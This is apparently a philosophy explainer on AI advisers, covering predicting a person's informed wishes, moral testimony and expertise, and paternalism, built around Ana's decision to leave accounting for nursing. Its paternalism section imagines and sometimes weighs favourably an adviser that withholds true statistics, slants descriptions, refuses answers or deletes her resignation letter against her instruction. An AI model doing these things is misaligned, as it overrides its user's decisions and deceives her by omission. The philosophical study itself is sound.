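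Ana can answer the first half of this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, Elizabeth Harman argues that someone who has helped to raise a much younger sibling has some evidence about what being a parent is like. Ana's two years of nursing her father should count for at least as much. Other philosophers think people can imagine new experiences by building on familiar ones, and *Expecting the Unexpected* argues that resemblances to past experiences often tell us enough to assign rational probabilities to how good a new one would be. Paul replies to Harman that a person who already knows enough about an experience won't find it transformative, because she has already been transformed. If so, far fewer career changes are transformative than it first appears.

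Statistics can help Ana judge what she can't imagine, but only if they apply to her. Sarah Moss gives the example of childbirth. Suppose half of mothers call it miraculous, but only 10% of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who doesn't know whether she will have an epidural can't conclude that her chance is 50%. With nursing, Ana may not even know which of her traits puts her in an unusual group.

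The change in what she cares about is harder to deal with, because it could remain when the machine has predicted everything. Suppose it works out how good each life would be by the values Ana has now and by those she would have after ten years on the wards. The marks, out of 100, are invented:

| | Accountant | Nurse |
|---|---|---|
| By Ana's present values | 70 | 55 |
| By the values she would have as a nurse | 40 | 80 |

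Ana will be glad of her choice whether she stays in accounting or becomes a nurse. The 80 for nursing and the 70 for accounting can't be compared directly, because they come from different sets of values and nothing ensures that a point means the same in both. A hedonist could compare the two lives by how much pleasure each contains, but an ideal adviser theorist has given up that measure. Nor can Ana simply trust the values she would end up with, since the choice itself may corrupt them. Dracula's bite may have done this to the vampires who recommend it, and cult members are often glad that they joined.

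Ana-Plus could still tell Ana that nursing would make her less interested in money and closer to her patients, and Ana could ask herself whether she wants to become such a person. Ana then treats the change in her values as one of the facts about nursing and judges it by her present ideals. This seems the most sensible approach, but it favours the present Ana, and Paul's point is that neither Ana has an obvious right to decide.

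### When neither option is better

Ruth Chang, a philosopher who studies hard choices, thinks that some of them would stay hard even with full information and unchanging values. Her argument, applied to Ana, goes like this:

1. Ana knows all the facts and judges that neither career is better for her than the other.
2. Her firm then offers her a raise of $500 a year. This makes accounting slightly better than it was.
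3. If the two careers had been exactly equal, accounting would now be better than nursing.
4. But Ana still judges that neither is better.
5. So the careers were not equal, although neither was better.

This doesn't mean she can't compare the two careers. She would have no difficulty if the nursing job were unpaid. Chang says that the careers are *on a par*, a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal.

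Railton allows that several options could tie for best, which he says would make a person's good plural, not problematic. An adviser can easily break a tie with any small advantage or a coin toss. But options on a par differ in important ways that a small advantage does not cancel out. Chang thinks Ana can settle the question by committing herself to one of them. If she commits to nursing, she gives herself a reason to be a nurse that she did not have before.

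If Chang is right, there may be nothing for the machine to find. It might predict with 90% confidence that Ana will commit to nursing, but the prediction wouldn't give her the reason to choose it, because that reason comes from her commitment. If she were told that nursing is what she really wants, she might even drift into it as if someone had already decided, and never commit to it.

Not everyone accepts parity. John Broome argues that cases like Ana's are vague, much as it can be unclear whether a man with thinning hair is bald. A simpler explanation is that Ana doesn't know which career is better and that $500 is too little to outweigh her doubt. More information would help if she is ignorant, but not if the careers are on a par, and the machine may have trouble telling which is the case. If its simulations of Ana split between the two careers and hardly respond to the raise, the careers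 may be on a par, or the machine may know too little about her.

### How well can anyone predict a person's wishes?

Most of the research on predicting a person's serious choices comes from medicine. When patients can't speak for themselves, doctors often ask a relative what the patient would have wanted. *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) combined 16 studies in which patients said which treatments they would choose in imagined situations, and their surrogates, the people who would decide for them, tried to guess their answers. The surrogates were right 68% of the time. They did no better when the patient had chosen them or had discussed treatment with them.

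An early proposal, the patient preference predictor, would use the preferences of similar patients to predict what a patient would want. Nathaniel Sharadin objected that bare statistics about other people are the wrong basis for a decision about a particular patient. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp et al., 2024) instead proposes training a language model on material such as the patient's own emails, social media posts and past treatment decisions. This partly answers Sharadin, but it creates a privacy problem, and people's emails may contain very little about whether they would want a ventilator. Some critics also object that even an accurate prediction is not a choice the patient has made. The article makes a case for building the system but does not report how accurate it would be.

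Researchers have tested simulated individuals mainly on surveys. Since people don't always give the same answer twice, a fair test compares the machine with the person's own consistency:

relative accuracy = share of answers the machine matches / share of answers the person repeats

In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model. The model matched about 69% of their answers to a large social survey. The participants repeated about 81% of their own answers two weeks later, so the model was 85% as accurate as the participants themselves. With only demographic facts, it was 71% as accurate, which suggests that the interviews helped. In *Twin-2K-500* (2025), Toubia and colleagues got similar results for about 2,000 people who had answered more than 500 questions.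 Their simulations matched about 72% of answers, while the people themselves repeated 82%.

These figures sound better than they are, because many survey questions have a popular answer. A machine that always gives that answer can score well without any information about the person, like the program that always answered "satisfied". A better test for Ana's purposes is whether the machine can predict who will differ from the rest. *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins* (Peng and colleagues, 2025) ran 19 experiments on simulations of this kind. The simulations matched people's answers about 75% of the time, but the correlation between simulated and real answers was only about 0.2, so the simulations accounted for about 4% (0.2 squared) of the differences between people. The models behind all these results are old by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones may do better.

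Even a perfect score would only show that a machine can predict what people say now. Lonnie would say that he wants milk, and an accurate simulation of him would give the same answer. To test whether a machine can predict informed wishes, researchers would have to record what people want, have the machine predict how a particular experience would change it, and ask them again after the experience. Ana's week of shadowing a nurse would be a small test of this kind. If the adviser wrote down beforehand which parts of the job she would like and dislike, she could check its predictions by Friday, though she still wouldn't know what she would want after ten years of nursing.

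## Can there be experts in right and wrong, and could a machine be one?

So far Ana has asked the adviser what would be good for her. Suppose she now asks whether it would be wrong to retrain if that meant breaking her promise to support her brother through his studies, and the adviser says yes but gives no reason. If a doctor told her that a mole was harmless, she could believe it without knowing why. It seems odder to accept that an act is wrong just because someone says so.

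Philosophers call a claim about right and wrong that one person passes to another *moral testimony*. *Moral Testimony* (Hills, 2013) uses the example of eating meat to show why relying on it is puzzling. You may take a friend's word that animals can suffer, or let her take you through the arguments about eating them and then judge those arguments yourself. But if she says only that eating meat is wrong, and you believe it because you trust her, many philosophers think you have done something odd or even wrong. Hills calls a moral claim given without reasons *pure* moral testimony. There is wide agreement that children may rely on it, as may adults with good reason to think their own judgement is too biased or flawed.

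Perhaps moral deference seems odd because there are no moral facts to be an expert on. McGrath (2011), in *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism*, treats this oddity as a problem for *moral realists*, who think there are such facts. If some moral facts are hard to find, some people should be better at finding them, and deferring to them should be as normal as deferring to geographers. Hills doubts that denying that moral knowledge exists would explain the oddity. Someone who thought there was no moral truth should stop making moral judgements, whereas people who refuse moral testimony want to make up their own minds. Sliwa (2012), in *In defense of moral testimony*, adds that the theories that most easily explain the oddity cannot account for moral disagreement.

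### What a bare verdict leaves out

Hills's own explanation is that testimony usually doesn't give people *moral understanding*, which she describes as a set of abilities. Suppose Ana's brother turned down a scholarship when she promised to help him, and that is why she would wrong him by retraining. To understand this, Ana must be able to follow the explanation, put it in her own words and draw the conclusion from it herself. She must also be able to do the same in similar cases, for example by seeing that the promise would matter less if her brother had since found a well-paid job. Just being told that retraining would be wrong gives her none of these abilities, which take practice.

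Moral understanding helps people judge new cases. Hills thinks they also need it for their actions to have *moral worth*, which means doing the right thing for the reasons that make it right. Kant compared a shopkeeper who gives correct change out of duty with one who does it out of self-interest. Hills adds a third, who does it only because somebody told him it was right. His motives may be good, but he isn't acting for the reasons that make it right.

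In *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, Howell (2014) imagines an app that answers moral questions. As Hills describes his view, a person could gain knowledge from moral testimony but still lack a good person's feelings and habits of thought. For example, someone might know that she should keep her promise but not care. Hills replies that people who make moral judgements themselves may not care either, and that trusting a reliable adviser could be a first step towards a better character.

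Sliwa objects that testimony can include reasons. If the adviser tells Ana that retraining would be wrong because her brother gave up a scholarship, she can learn both that it is wrong and why. Chatbots usually give reasons unprompted, so Hills's argument counts more against stopping at the verdict than against using a moral adviser. Hills thinks deference is less than ideal but sometimes acceptable. A temperate person would drink one glass of wine, but someone who can't stop at one should not copy her. Similarly, some people with poor moral judgement would do better to find someone who can tell them what to do.

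### How would anyone recognise a moral expert?

We can check astronomers' predictions by seeing whether eclipses happen when they say, but McGrath thinks we have no similar independent check on moral experts. To score the adviser's answers to hard moral questions, Ana would have to work out the right answers herself, and if she could do that she would hardly need the adviser. McGrath does not conclude that people can't learn about morality from others. In a review of her book *Moral Knowledge*, Phillips (2020) quotes her working hypothesis that people can acquire moral knowledge in any of the ways they acquire ordinary empirical knowledge.

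Sliwa has three replies:

- **The check would rule out other experts too.** A patient can't test her doctor by asking what cures cancer, because nobody knows the answer.
- **We manage without a check elsewhere.** We can't assess other people's eyesight without trusting our own senses, or their mathematics without trusting some mathematical reasoning.
- **The check is missing for our own judgement as well.** If Ana can't verify the adviser's moral record, she can't verify her own.

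The first reply is weaker than it looks, because researchers eventually settle many open medical questions and a patient can tell whether her headache has gone away. The last reply is stronger because it removes a reason for Ana to prefer her own judgement, though it doesn't show why she should prefer the adviser's.

Sliwa says that, for that, Ana only needs grounds for thinking the adviser is more reliable on this particular question. Her own bias may be one such ground. Sliwa describes a couple who wonder whether it is fair to ask the groom's wealthier parents to pay more towards the wedding. They ask a friend because they would have to cover any shortfall themselves. Ana, who wants to be a nurse, may likewise be too quick to decide that her promise no longer binds her.

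Skill is another basis for moral expertise. Sliwa compares seeing that a situation is unfair to reading X-rays, which people learn to do by looking at many of them. Someone with many siblings may have had more practice at judging fairness than an only child.

Neither ground helps much with controversial questions. Sliwa thinks the problem in the example of eating meat is that another equally sensible friend might have given the opposite answer. She compares it to owning a painting that some experts attribute to Monet and others call a fake. The owner can't settle the matter by believing whichever expert she happens to ask. Similarly, Ana can't settle whether eating meat is wrong by asking one chatbot. Her question about the promise is easier, because most people might agree on the answer once they knew about the scholarship.

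We could also test an adviser by looking at how people's lives go after they take its moral advice. If its users keep repairing their friendships, that is some evidence that it understands how people should treat each other. But doing the right thing can also make life worse. Ana might be right to keep her promise even if she then spends five dull years in accounting. How much weight to give such results also depends on one's moral theory. A utilitarian would care mainly about how everyone's lives went, while a Kantian might be more interested in whether Ana had treated her brother merely as a means. Cholbi argues more generally that the conditions for being a moral expert depend on moral theory.

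### When other people bear the risk

David Enoch argues in *Moral Deference* that people have a duty, other things being equal, to minimise their risk of acting wrongly, so deferring to an expert can be admirable and even morally required if it lowers that risk.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Ana would judge 75 out of 100 dilemmas like hers correctly and the adviser would judge 90 correctly. If she always deferred, she would act wrongly in 10 cases instead of 25. If she insists on thinking for herself, the 15 extra mistakes hurt other people, such as her brother. When she ignores good advice about her own happiness, she is the one who suffers. So deference seems *more* urgent in moral matters than in personal ones, which reverses the original puzzle.

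Enoch's condition that everything else is equal matters because some wrongs are worse than others. Suppose each of Ana's 25 mistakes does 1 unit of harm. Seven of the adviser's 10 mistakes also do 1 unit each, but the other three each ruin someone's life and do 20 units. Ana's mistakes add up to 25 units and the adviser's to 67. She would do less harm by trusting herself, even though the adviser is right more often.

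Enoch agrees that moral deference seems fishy, and explains this by the emotions that usually go with moral judgements. We want Ana to feel bad about what would happen to her brother, not just about doing something that counts as wrong. If she simply defers, she may feel bad only about doing wrong. Enoch also points out that people are uneasy about relying on any opaque evidence in moral matters. An AI adviser whose workings nobody can inspect would cause the same unease even if it were very reliable.

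Sliwa's most extreme example is Sam, who sees a child drowning but can't decide whether a rescue is worth ruining his expensive suit. He phones a friend, who tells him to save the child. Sam's call is disturbing because he needed to make it. But given his poor moral judgement, calling was the best thing he could do, just as a colour-blind person does best to ask others about colours.

Now suppose Ana knows that the adviser is more reliable than she is on questions like hers. McGrath's worry about identifying experts no longer applies, and neither does Sliwa's about controversy. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* attributes the oddity of moral deference to the fact that it is odd to defer to someone no better placed to judge than you are, but that explanation doesn't apply to Ana's case either.

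Hills's and Howell's objections still hold, because an accurate verdict doesn't give Ana understanding or make her care. But it is hard to see why her brother should face a greater risk so that she can develop her character. Howell concedes that the risk of acting wrongly might almost always outweigh the value of working things out for oneself. Ana should probably follow the adviser on this decision and also try to understand the reasons. Deferring on every moral question would be worse, because she would get no practice.

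### What a machine would need

A person can know what is right without being good at doing it. In *Epistemic Authorities and Skilled Agents*, Bina, Bonicalzi and Croce compare accounts of the moral expert as an epistemic authority, as a skilled agent, and as a mixture of both. They argue that no single account covers all moral expertise. If so, a machine could give good moral advice without having virtues of its own, much as a good football coach may be a poor player.

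To be an expert in right and wrong, a machine would need more than good arguments. Philosophers have made ingenious arguments both for and against eating meat, and a language model can write a persuasive case for either side on request.

Consistency is also necessary but not sufficient. An adviser that told everyone to keep every promise, whatever the cost, would be perfectly consistent.

Machines have a more obvious advantage in impartiality. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021), in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, describe a surgeon who was woken at 3 a.m. and had a few minutes to decide which patient should get a kidney. He was groggy, had no time to read the charts and presumably liked some of his patients more than others. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg list ignorance, confusion and bias as common sources of moral error. They want to use AI to predict what people would judge without them:

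1. Use surveys and experiments to find out which features of a case people consider morally relevant. For kidneys, many respondents mentioned how many dependents a patient has and whether the patient has a record of violent crime.
2. Use machine learning to model how people weigh these features.
3. Correct the model so that it predicts what informed, rational and impartial people would say.

This method has the advantage of criticising people by their own standards, since hardly anyone defends a judgement by saying it was biased. But it may preserve their mistakes. If nearly everyone in a society thought that a patient's caste was morally relevant, the surveys would put caste on the list. The machine could remove it only by showing that the belief rested on ignorance, confusion or bias. Someone would have to decide what counts as bias, which is partly a moral question.

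A machine could also be too impartial. It has no brother, and it might treat Ana's brother as a stranger when weighing his interests against those of the patients she would help. Most people think a promise to a brother gives him a special claim on Ana. A good adviser would have to recognise this without just taking her side.

Knowing how much such a claim matters in a particular case takes what Aristotle called *phronesis*, or practical wisdom. A practically wise person deliberates well about how to live as a whole and sees which details of a situation matter. She might notice that Ana's brother has mentioned evening classes three times and may be trying to release her from the promise. People usually develop this ability through experience, such as having to face someone they let down. A language model has no such experience, although its training text describes far more promises than anyone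 could make in a lifetime.

This may not prevent it from giving wise advice. A forecaster doesn't need to have feelings to predict them, and the same could be true of judgements about promises. But researchers can check forecasts of feelings against what people later report, and they have no similar way to check whether Ana acted wrongly.

Nir Eisikovits and Dan Feldman have a different worry, which would remain even if a machine could do everything a wise person does. They argue that people would lose their own practical wisdom by practising it less. One compromise is for Ana to judge first, then read the adviser's opinion and try to understand any difference. She would still be using her judgement, and she would learn from her mistakes. But if the adviser's judgement is better than hers, she will usually have to give way when they disagree, so the compromise changes how she learns more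 than what she does.

Giubilini, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) complain in *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself* that most designs for artificial moral advisers treat a person's values as fixed. A wise adviser would need to notice if those values were changing.

### How people rate machines' moral advice

Many people are impressed by the moral advice that language models give. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o's advice with that of Kwame Anthony Appiah, a philosopher who answers readers' questions in the New York Times column "The Ethicist". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas. On average, they rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, but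 the ratings for nuance did not differ significantly.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told Scientific American that such findings should be treated with some skepticism, given how difficult the column's questions are. The raters could not look up the right answers, and they may have preferred advice that agreed with them or that was clear and kind.

Some evidence suggests that style matters. Eyal Aharoni and colleagues had 286 people compare ten pairs of moral evaluations, each with one by a human and one by an AI. The Psychologist reports that people tended to rate the AI's evaluations as more virtuous, intelligent and trustworthy. University undergraduates wrote the human evaluations, so this was an easier comparison for the AI than the one with Appiah. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, a published reply, attributes the high ratings to the AI's writing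 style.

Christian Terwiesch and Lennart Meincke tried to remove differences in style by giving GPT-4 an example of Appiah's writing to imitate when it answered 20 questions from "The Ethicist," according to Knowledge at Wharton. Their raters included a panel of ethics experts, among them four pastors. The researchers found no significant difference in how useful the raters thought the two sets of advice were. This fits the suspicion that style explains part of GPT-4o's lead over Appiah, but the result may also reflect GPT-4 being the older model.

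Myers and Everett found in 2025 that people trust the same moral advice less when they believe it comes from an AI. The advice is equally good whoever they think wrote it, so at least one of the two levels of trust must be wrong.

### Evidence of real expertise

In any field, being rated an expert differs from being one, but in ethics the two are harder to tell apart. Suppose 70% of raters think it is permissible for Ana to break her promise, and each rater marks advice correct if it agrees with them. An adviser that repeats the majority view scores 70% and one that disagrees scores 30%, even if the majority is wrong.

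Researchers can catch some mistakes without knowing the right answers. In 2023, Sebastian Krügel and colleagues asked an early version of ChatGPT whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. It sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against, so at least some of its advice was wrong, whatever the right answer is. When the researchers showed these answers to Americans, the advice shifted their judgements towards the position it took. Yet about 80% said they would have judged the same way without it.

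Vanessa Cheung and colleagues found subtler problems in 2025, when they compared several language models' answers to 22 dilemmas with those of 285 Americans. The models' answers were more altruistic than people's when self-interest conflicted with the common good. They also showed a stronger *omission bias*, a preference for doing nothing even if acting would do more good. In further experiments, most of the models leaned towards answering "no", so their advice could change when the researchers reworded the question. Ana might ask whether she should retrain, then whether she should stay in accounting, and get "no" both times.

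The omission bias is less damaging than the sensitivity to wording. A utilitarian would count the omission bias as a mistake, but many other philosophers think that doing harm is worse than allowing it, and might say that the models were right and the Americans too willing to act. No moral theory makes Ana's duty to her brother depend on how she words her question, so a model that changes its verdict with the wording is unreliable by anyone's standards.

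Researchers could look for more mistakes of this kind by telling a story from Ana's point of view and then from her brother's, or by changing a patient's race in a question about kidneys. To test the raters, they could ask a model to defend the opposite conclusion in equally polished prose. If the raters still called the advice wise, they would mostly be judging the prose.

An adviser that passed all these tests might still be consistently wrong. Stronger evidence could come from people who disagree about moral theory. If utilitarians, Kantians and Aristotelians often changed their minds after hearing a model's reasons, and still agreed with it a year later, that would be hard to explain by style alone. They would also have to hear equally polished arguments for the opposite view, since a persuasive enough model could win them over without being right. Even this would work only on questions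 where moral theories can converge, which may well include whether to keep a promise to a brother, but perhaps not whether to eat meat.

Ana can do a small version of these tests herself by describing her situation to the adviser as if she were her brother. If its verdict on whether the promise is binding changes, she shouldn't rely on that verdict. She should also talk to her brother, because he may remember the promise differently and can release her from it, which no expert can do.

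## When does advice become paternalism?

Ana's brother releases her from the promise, and she decides to retrain. She writes a letter of resignation and asks her adviser, which has access to her email, to send it. The adviser still forecasts a 5 for nursing. At some point along the way, it might do any of these things for her own good:

1. **Answer when asked.** Ana asks whether she should resign. The adviser says no and explains why.
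2. **Warn unasked.** Ana asks it only to check the letter's spelling, and it adds that people like her tend to be less satisfied as nurses.
3. **Stress one side truthfully.** Ana asks what nursing is like. It describes night shifts at length and grateful patients in half a sentence, all of it true.
4. **Leave out a true statistic.** It tells her the average is 5, but not that about a quarter of such people end up more satisfied than she is now, because she would probably assume she was one of them.
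5. **Decline to answer.** Ana asks for a forecast and it refuses, so that she will work the question out for herself.
6. **Set a default.** Ana doesn't say when to send the letter, so it picks a date a month away, which she can change with one click.
7. **Cancel the letter.** Ana tells it to send the letter today, and it deletes the letter instead.

Nearly everyone would agree that the plain answer isn't paternalistic and that the cancelled letter is. Philosophers' definitions of paternalism disagree about most of the other cases.

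### Interference, substitution and doubt

Gerald Dworkin's definition is the usual starting point. In the version he gives in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* (2002), X acts paternalistically towards Y if three conditions hold:

1. X's act or omission interferes with Y's liberty or autonomy.
2. Y has not consented to it.
3. X does it only because X believes it will improve Y's welfare, or otherwise promote Y's interests, values or good.

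Cancelling the letter meets all three conditions. The unasked warning does not meet the first, because learning something leaves Ana as free as before. Leaving out the statistic is harder to classify, because Dworkin counts withholding information as interference if the person has a right to it. Whether the omission is paternalistic therefore depends on what an adviser owes its users. *Internal and External Paternalism* widens the first condition to include interference with a person's decision-making, which would probably cover both the missing statistic and the one-sided description.

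Seana Shiffrin's 2000 definition of paternalism doesn't require any loss of liberty. On her account, paternalists substitute their own judgement or agency for another person's, on a matter properly under that person's control, because they regard their own as superior. One of her examples is a man who refuses to help a friend build shelves because he thinks she asks for help too often. She has no right to his help, but he has still put his view of what is good for her in place of her own. An AI adviser that declines to give a user a forecast so that she will learn to think for herself is paternalistic in the same way.

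Shiffrin doesn't require paternalism to aim at the person's own good, either. If Ana were raising money for a hospice and the adviser secretly rewrote her appeal because the adviser's wording was likely to raise more, Shiffrin could call this paternalistic even though only the hospice would benefit. Cholbi's *Paternalism and our Rational Powers* defends a related view, that paternalism is wrong because it fails to respect a person's rational will about which ends to pursue or how to pursue them.

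Jonathan Quong's 2011 definition depends on motive. Someone acts paternalistically if he tries to benefit another person because he doubts that she would make the right decision, even with the relevant information. Suppose the nursing school withdraws Ana's place an hour before her letter is due to go out, and the adviser stops the letter because she hasn't heard. This meets Dworkin's conditions for paternalism, since the adviser interferes without Ana's consent and for her own good. But it isn't paternalism under Quong's definition, because nothing about the act implies that she would decide badly once she knew.

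### Can giving reasons be paternalistic?

Philosophers often treat rational persuasion as the respectful alternative to paternalism. In *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism*, Tsai (2014) argues that rational persuasion can itself be paternalistic when it is motivated by distrust of the other person's agency, conveys that distrust, and intrudes on decisions that are hers to make.

An unrequested warning could be paternalistic. Ana, for example, may have spent a year reading about nursing and told the adviser that she has made up her mind. If she asks for a spelling check and it lists five well-known drawbacks of the job, it implies that she hasn't thought of them and makes it harder for her to reach her own conclusion in her own time. The same warning would be unobjectionable if she didn't already know about the drawbacks.

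*Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect* (2017) agrees that giving reasons can be objectionable, but holds that what makes it wrong is going against the person's will. An adviser can apply this test more easily, because Ana can say she wants no more career advice. The test works less well when something new happens, because she can't decide whether she wants to hear about the withdrawn place before she knows there is anything to hear.

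Keeping quiet can also be disrespectful. *The Ethics of Persuasion* (Galley, 2026) treats offering people reasons on moral matters as an essential way of recognising their rational agency. If the same holds for personal matters, an adviser that withholds its reasons because it thinks Ana couldn't cope with them shows as much distrust as one that keeps repeating them.

### Managing what someone knows

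Alvin Goldman introduced the term *epistemic paternalism* in 1991 to describe controlling what information people receive so that they judge better. His examples include courts that keep a defendant's past crimes from the jury because jurors might give them too much weight. Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij, who defended the practice in a 2013 book, defines it as interfering with someone's inquiry, without consulting her, to improve her beliefs.

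Leaving out a statistic could make a person's estimate more accurate. In an invented example, the right figure for the chance that someone with Ana's profile ends up above 6 is 25%. If Ana hears only that the average is 5, she puts her chance at 15%. If she also hears that a quarter of people end up above 6, she assumes that she belongs to that quarter and puts it at 60%.

But Ana's chance may be higher than 25%, given her two years of nursing her father. Ahlstrom-Vij thinks that epistemic paternalism is justified only if the evidence makes it likely that everyone it affects will judge better. An adviser with millions of users could rarely show this, because some users will have good reason to think they are exceptions. The comparison with juries is also weaker than it looks, because jurors decide someone else's fate under public rules of evidence, whereas Ana is deciding about her own life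 and doesn't know that the adviser has left anything out. The adviser could instead give her the statistic and add that most people wrongly assume they are in the lucky quarter.

The table applies the definitions to the seven acts, assuming that the adviser acts because Ana would otherwise be likely to choose badly.

| What the adviser does | Dworkin | Shiffrin | Quong | Epistemic paternalism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
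| Answers when asked | No | No | No | No |
| Warns unasked | No | No, if Ana still does the weighing | Yes, unless it only supplies a fact she lacks | No |
| Stresses one side truthfully | Only if slanting the picture interferes with her autonomy | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it aims at better beliefs |
| Leaves out a true statistic | Only if she has a right to it | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it aims at better beliefs |
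| Declines to answer | Only if she has a right to an answer | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it aims at better judgement |
| Sets a default | Disputed | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cancels the letter | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Dworkin's, Shiffrin's and Quong's definitions all refer to what the paternalist believes, and an AI adviser may not believe anything. One solution is to look at its makers, who may have chosen the default because they expected users to choose badly. Another is to stop asking about beliefs and intentions. In *A Third Theory of Paternalism*, Cornell argues that paternalism is objectionable because it expresses that the other person can't make good judgements for herself, and that it is therefore wrong in the way an insult is. In one of his examples, a government offers gay people free therapy to change their orientation so that they will be happier. The offer takes no options away, but it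 still seems paternalistic. Similarly, a company could insult its users through software that has no opinion of them.

### When a person isn't choosing freely

Calling an act paternalistic doesn't settle whether it is wrong. Joel Feinberg distinguished *soft paternalism*, which allows interference only when a choice isn't substantially voluntary or when someone needs time to find out whether it is, from *hard paternalism*, which also allows it when the choice is fully voluntary. In John Stuart Mill's standard example, a man is about to cross an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, a soft paternalist would hold him back, but would let him cross if he already knew about the danger.

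Tsai's *Paternalism and Intimate Relationships* lists intoxication, ignorance and serious psychological disorders among the things that make a choice less voluntary. If Ana came home drunk after an argument with her manager and, at 2 a.m., told the adviser to send her resignation letter, a soft paternalist would let it hold the letter until morning. If she repeated the instruction over breakfast, the adviser would have to send it, however badly it expected resigning to turn out for her. The adviser could also hold the letter if Ana didn't know that the school had withdrawn her place, but only until it had told her.

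Dworkin separately distinguishes *weak* paternalism, which corrects only mistakes about how to reach one's goals, from *strong* paternalism, which also corrects the goals. Ana might want to be a nurse because she thinks nurses work regular hours, or because she thinks caring for sick people is worth the tiredness. A weak paternalist could object to the first reason but not the second. Her adviser may have trouble telling which reason she has, since both lead to the same letter.

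### Does knowing better give anyone the right to decide?

Mill's *harm principle*, from *On Liberty* (1859), is the best-known argument against overruling people for their own good. It allows society to use force or pressure against an adult only to prevent harm to others. Her own good is a reason to argue or plead with her, but not to compel her.

In *Paternalism* (1972), Dworkin points out that Mill relies on two kinds of argument. One is that people usually do better when others leave them to run their own lives. This supports a presumption against interfering but not an absolute ban, since there could be exceptions. The other is that free choice has value in itself. Dworkin thinks even this argument allows some paternalism. For example, Mill would not let people sell themselves into slavery, because they would lose the freedom this argument is meant to protect.

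The argument that people do better when left alone depends on what they know and what outsiders know. Mill says that even ordinary people have far better means of knowing their own feelings and circumstances than anyone else, while outsiders rely on general presumptions that may be wrong or misapplied. This was a sound point against a Victorian official, but it is less obviously true of an AI adviser that has ten years of a user's messages. It might notice that she has grown tired of every new job within six months, which she has forgotten. Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar and co-author of *Nudge*, a 2008 book on steering people's choices without taking options away, takes up this part of Mill's case in *Liberal AI* (2026). Replying to him, Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge* objects that Mill also valued choosing because it develops a person's judgement, which better data can't do for her.

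Mill also claims that each person is the one most *interested* in her own well-being, and data does not weaken that part of his claim. An adviser might know Ana better than she does while serving a company that earns more if she stays in accounting.

Even a well-informed and loyal adviser would need something more to be entitled to decide. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), David Estlund considers the argument that political experts should rule:

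1. There are better and worse political decisions.
2. Some people know better than others which are which.
3. So those people should have political power.

Estlund accepts the first two claims for the sake of argument but rejects the inference from them to the third. He calls this inference the *expert/boss fallacy*, because being right doesn't by itself make someone the boss. He thinks political power needs a justification that all reasonable points of view could accept, and people can reasonably disagree about who the experts are.

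Estlund is writing about governments. In private life, Raz's normal justification thesis might give a better-informed adviser authority over Ana, but Raz excludes matters on which deciding for oneself is more important than deciding correctly. These plausibly include the choice of a career but not spelling.

### The case for steering

Sunstein thinks AI could help people who choose badly without taking away their freedom to choose. His *Brave New World?* (2024) describes *choice engines*, tools that ask people about themselves and their preferences and then recommend what to choose. A choice engine for cars might rank three models as good, better and best for a particular buyer.

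His main argument is that people differ. Calorie labels seem to have more effect on people without self-control problems than on people with them. Some people would pay to avoid reports on their home energy use, while others value them highly. A single policy can therefore help people who don't need it and burden the rest, whereas a choice engine could treat each person differently.

Sunstein also cites a study by Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues, in which car buyers treated a dollar of future fuel costs as only 16 to 39 cents of the purchase price. If a car cost $2,000 more than its rival but saved $5,000 in fuel, in today's money, such buyers would value the saving at $800 to $1,950. They would choose the cheaper car and end up $3,000 worse off. Sunstein calls costs that people impose on their future selves *internalities*. A choice engine could reduce them by showing the full cost or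 putting the economical car first.

A moderately paternalistic choice engine might ask "are you sure?" or require extra clicks, and a highly paternalistic one might block every option but the one it rates best. Setting a default would be near the mild end of this range, and cancelling Ana's letter would be near the forceful end. Sunstein favours a good deal of freedom of choice, but treats it as a presumption that large enough losses can outweigh. He adds in *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics* that people who reject a nudge may have good reasons.

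In *Against Autonomy*, Sarah Conly argues that people are so often irrational that their choices defeat their own goals, so governments should in many cases stop them from making those choices. She is concerned with mistakes about means, such as smoking despite wanting a long life. She would allow a coercive measure only if it serves people's own long-term ends, works, does more good than harm and is the most efficient way to achieve the result.

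Judging by the satisfaction scores, it seems better to cancel letters like Ana's. Imagine 100 people with her profile who are about to resign, all currently at 6, whose ratings as nurses would follow the bell curve used earlier. Cancelling every letter would spare about 75 of them a total loss of 123 points and deny the other 25 a total gain of 23. But a warning might work better. Everyone who heeded it would stay at 6, so it would beat cancellation if those who resigned anyway averaged more than 6 as nurses. That could happen if most of them had private reasons like Ana's years with her father, but they might just be the most hopeful, and nobody could tell without following them up.

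Even if the case for cancellation were slightly stronger than the case against it, it would be hard to justify under Conly's own conditions. Almost no one's long-term goals include getting lung cancer, but many people have goals that nursing would serve. A car buyer's mistake can be measured in dollars, while whether Ana's pride in her work outweighs her tiredness depends partly on what she values.

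### Nudges that adapt to the person

The legal scholar Karen Yeung worries about personalisation, which Sunstein counts as an advantage. *‘Hypernudge’* (Yeung, 2016) compares a speed bump with Google Maps. The bump treats every vehicle alike, including ambulances. Google Maps tracks each driver, and if she ignores a suggestion, it works out a new one from her current location. Yeung calls this kind of steering a *hypernudge*. It adjusts to the person's behaviour and to trends across the population, and sends data about her to its designer.

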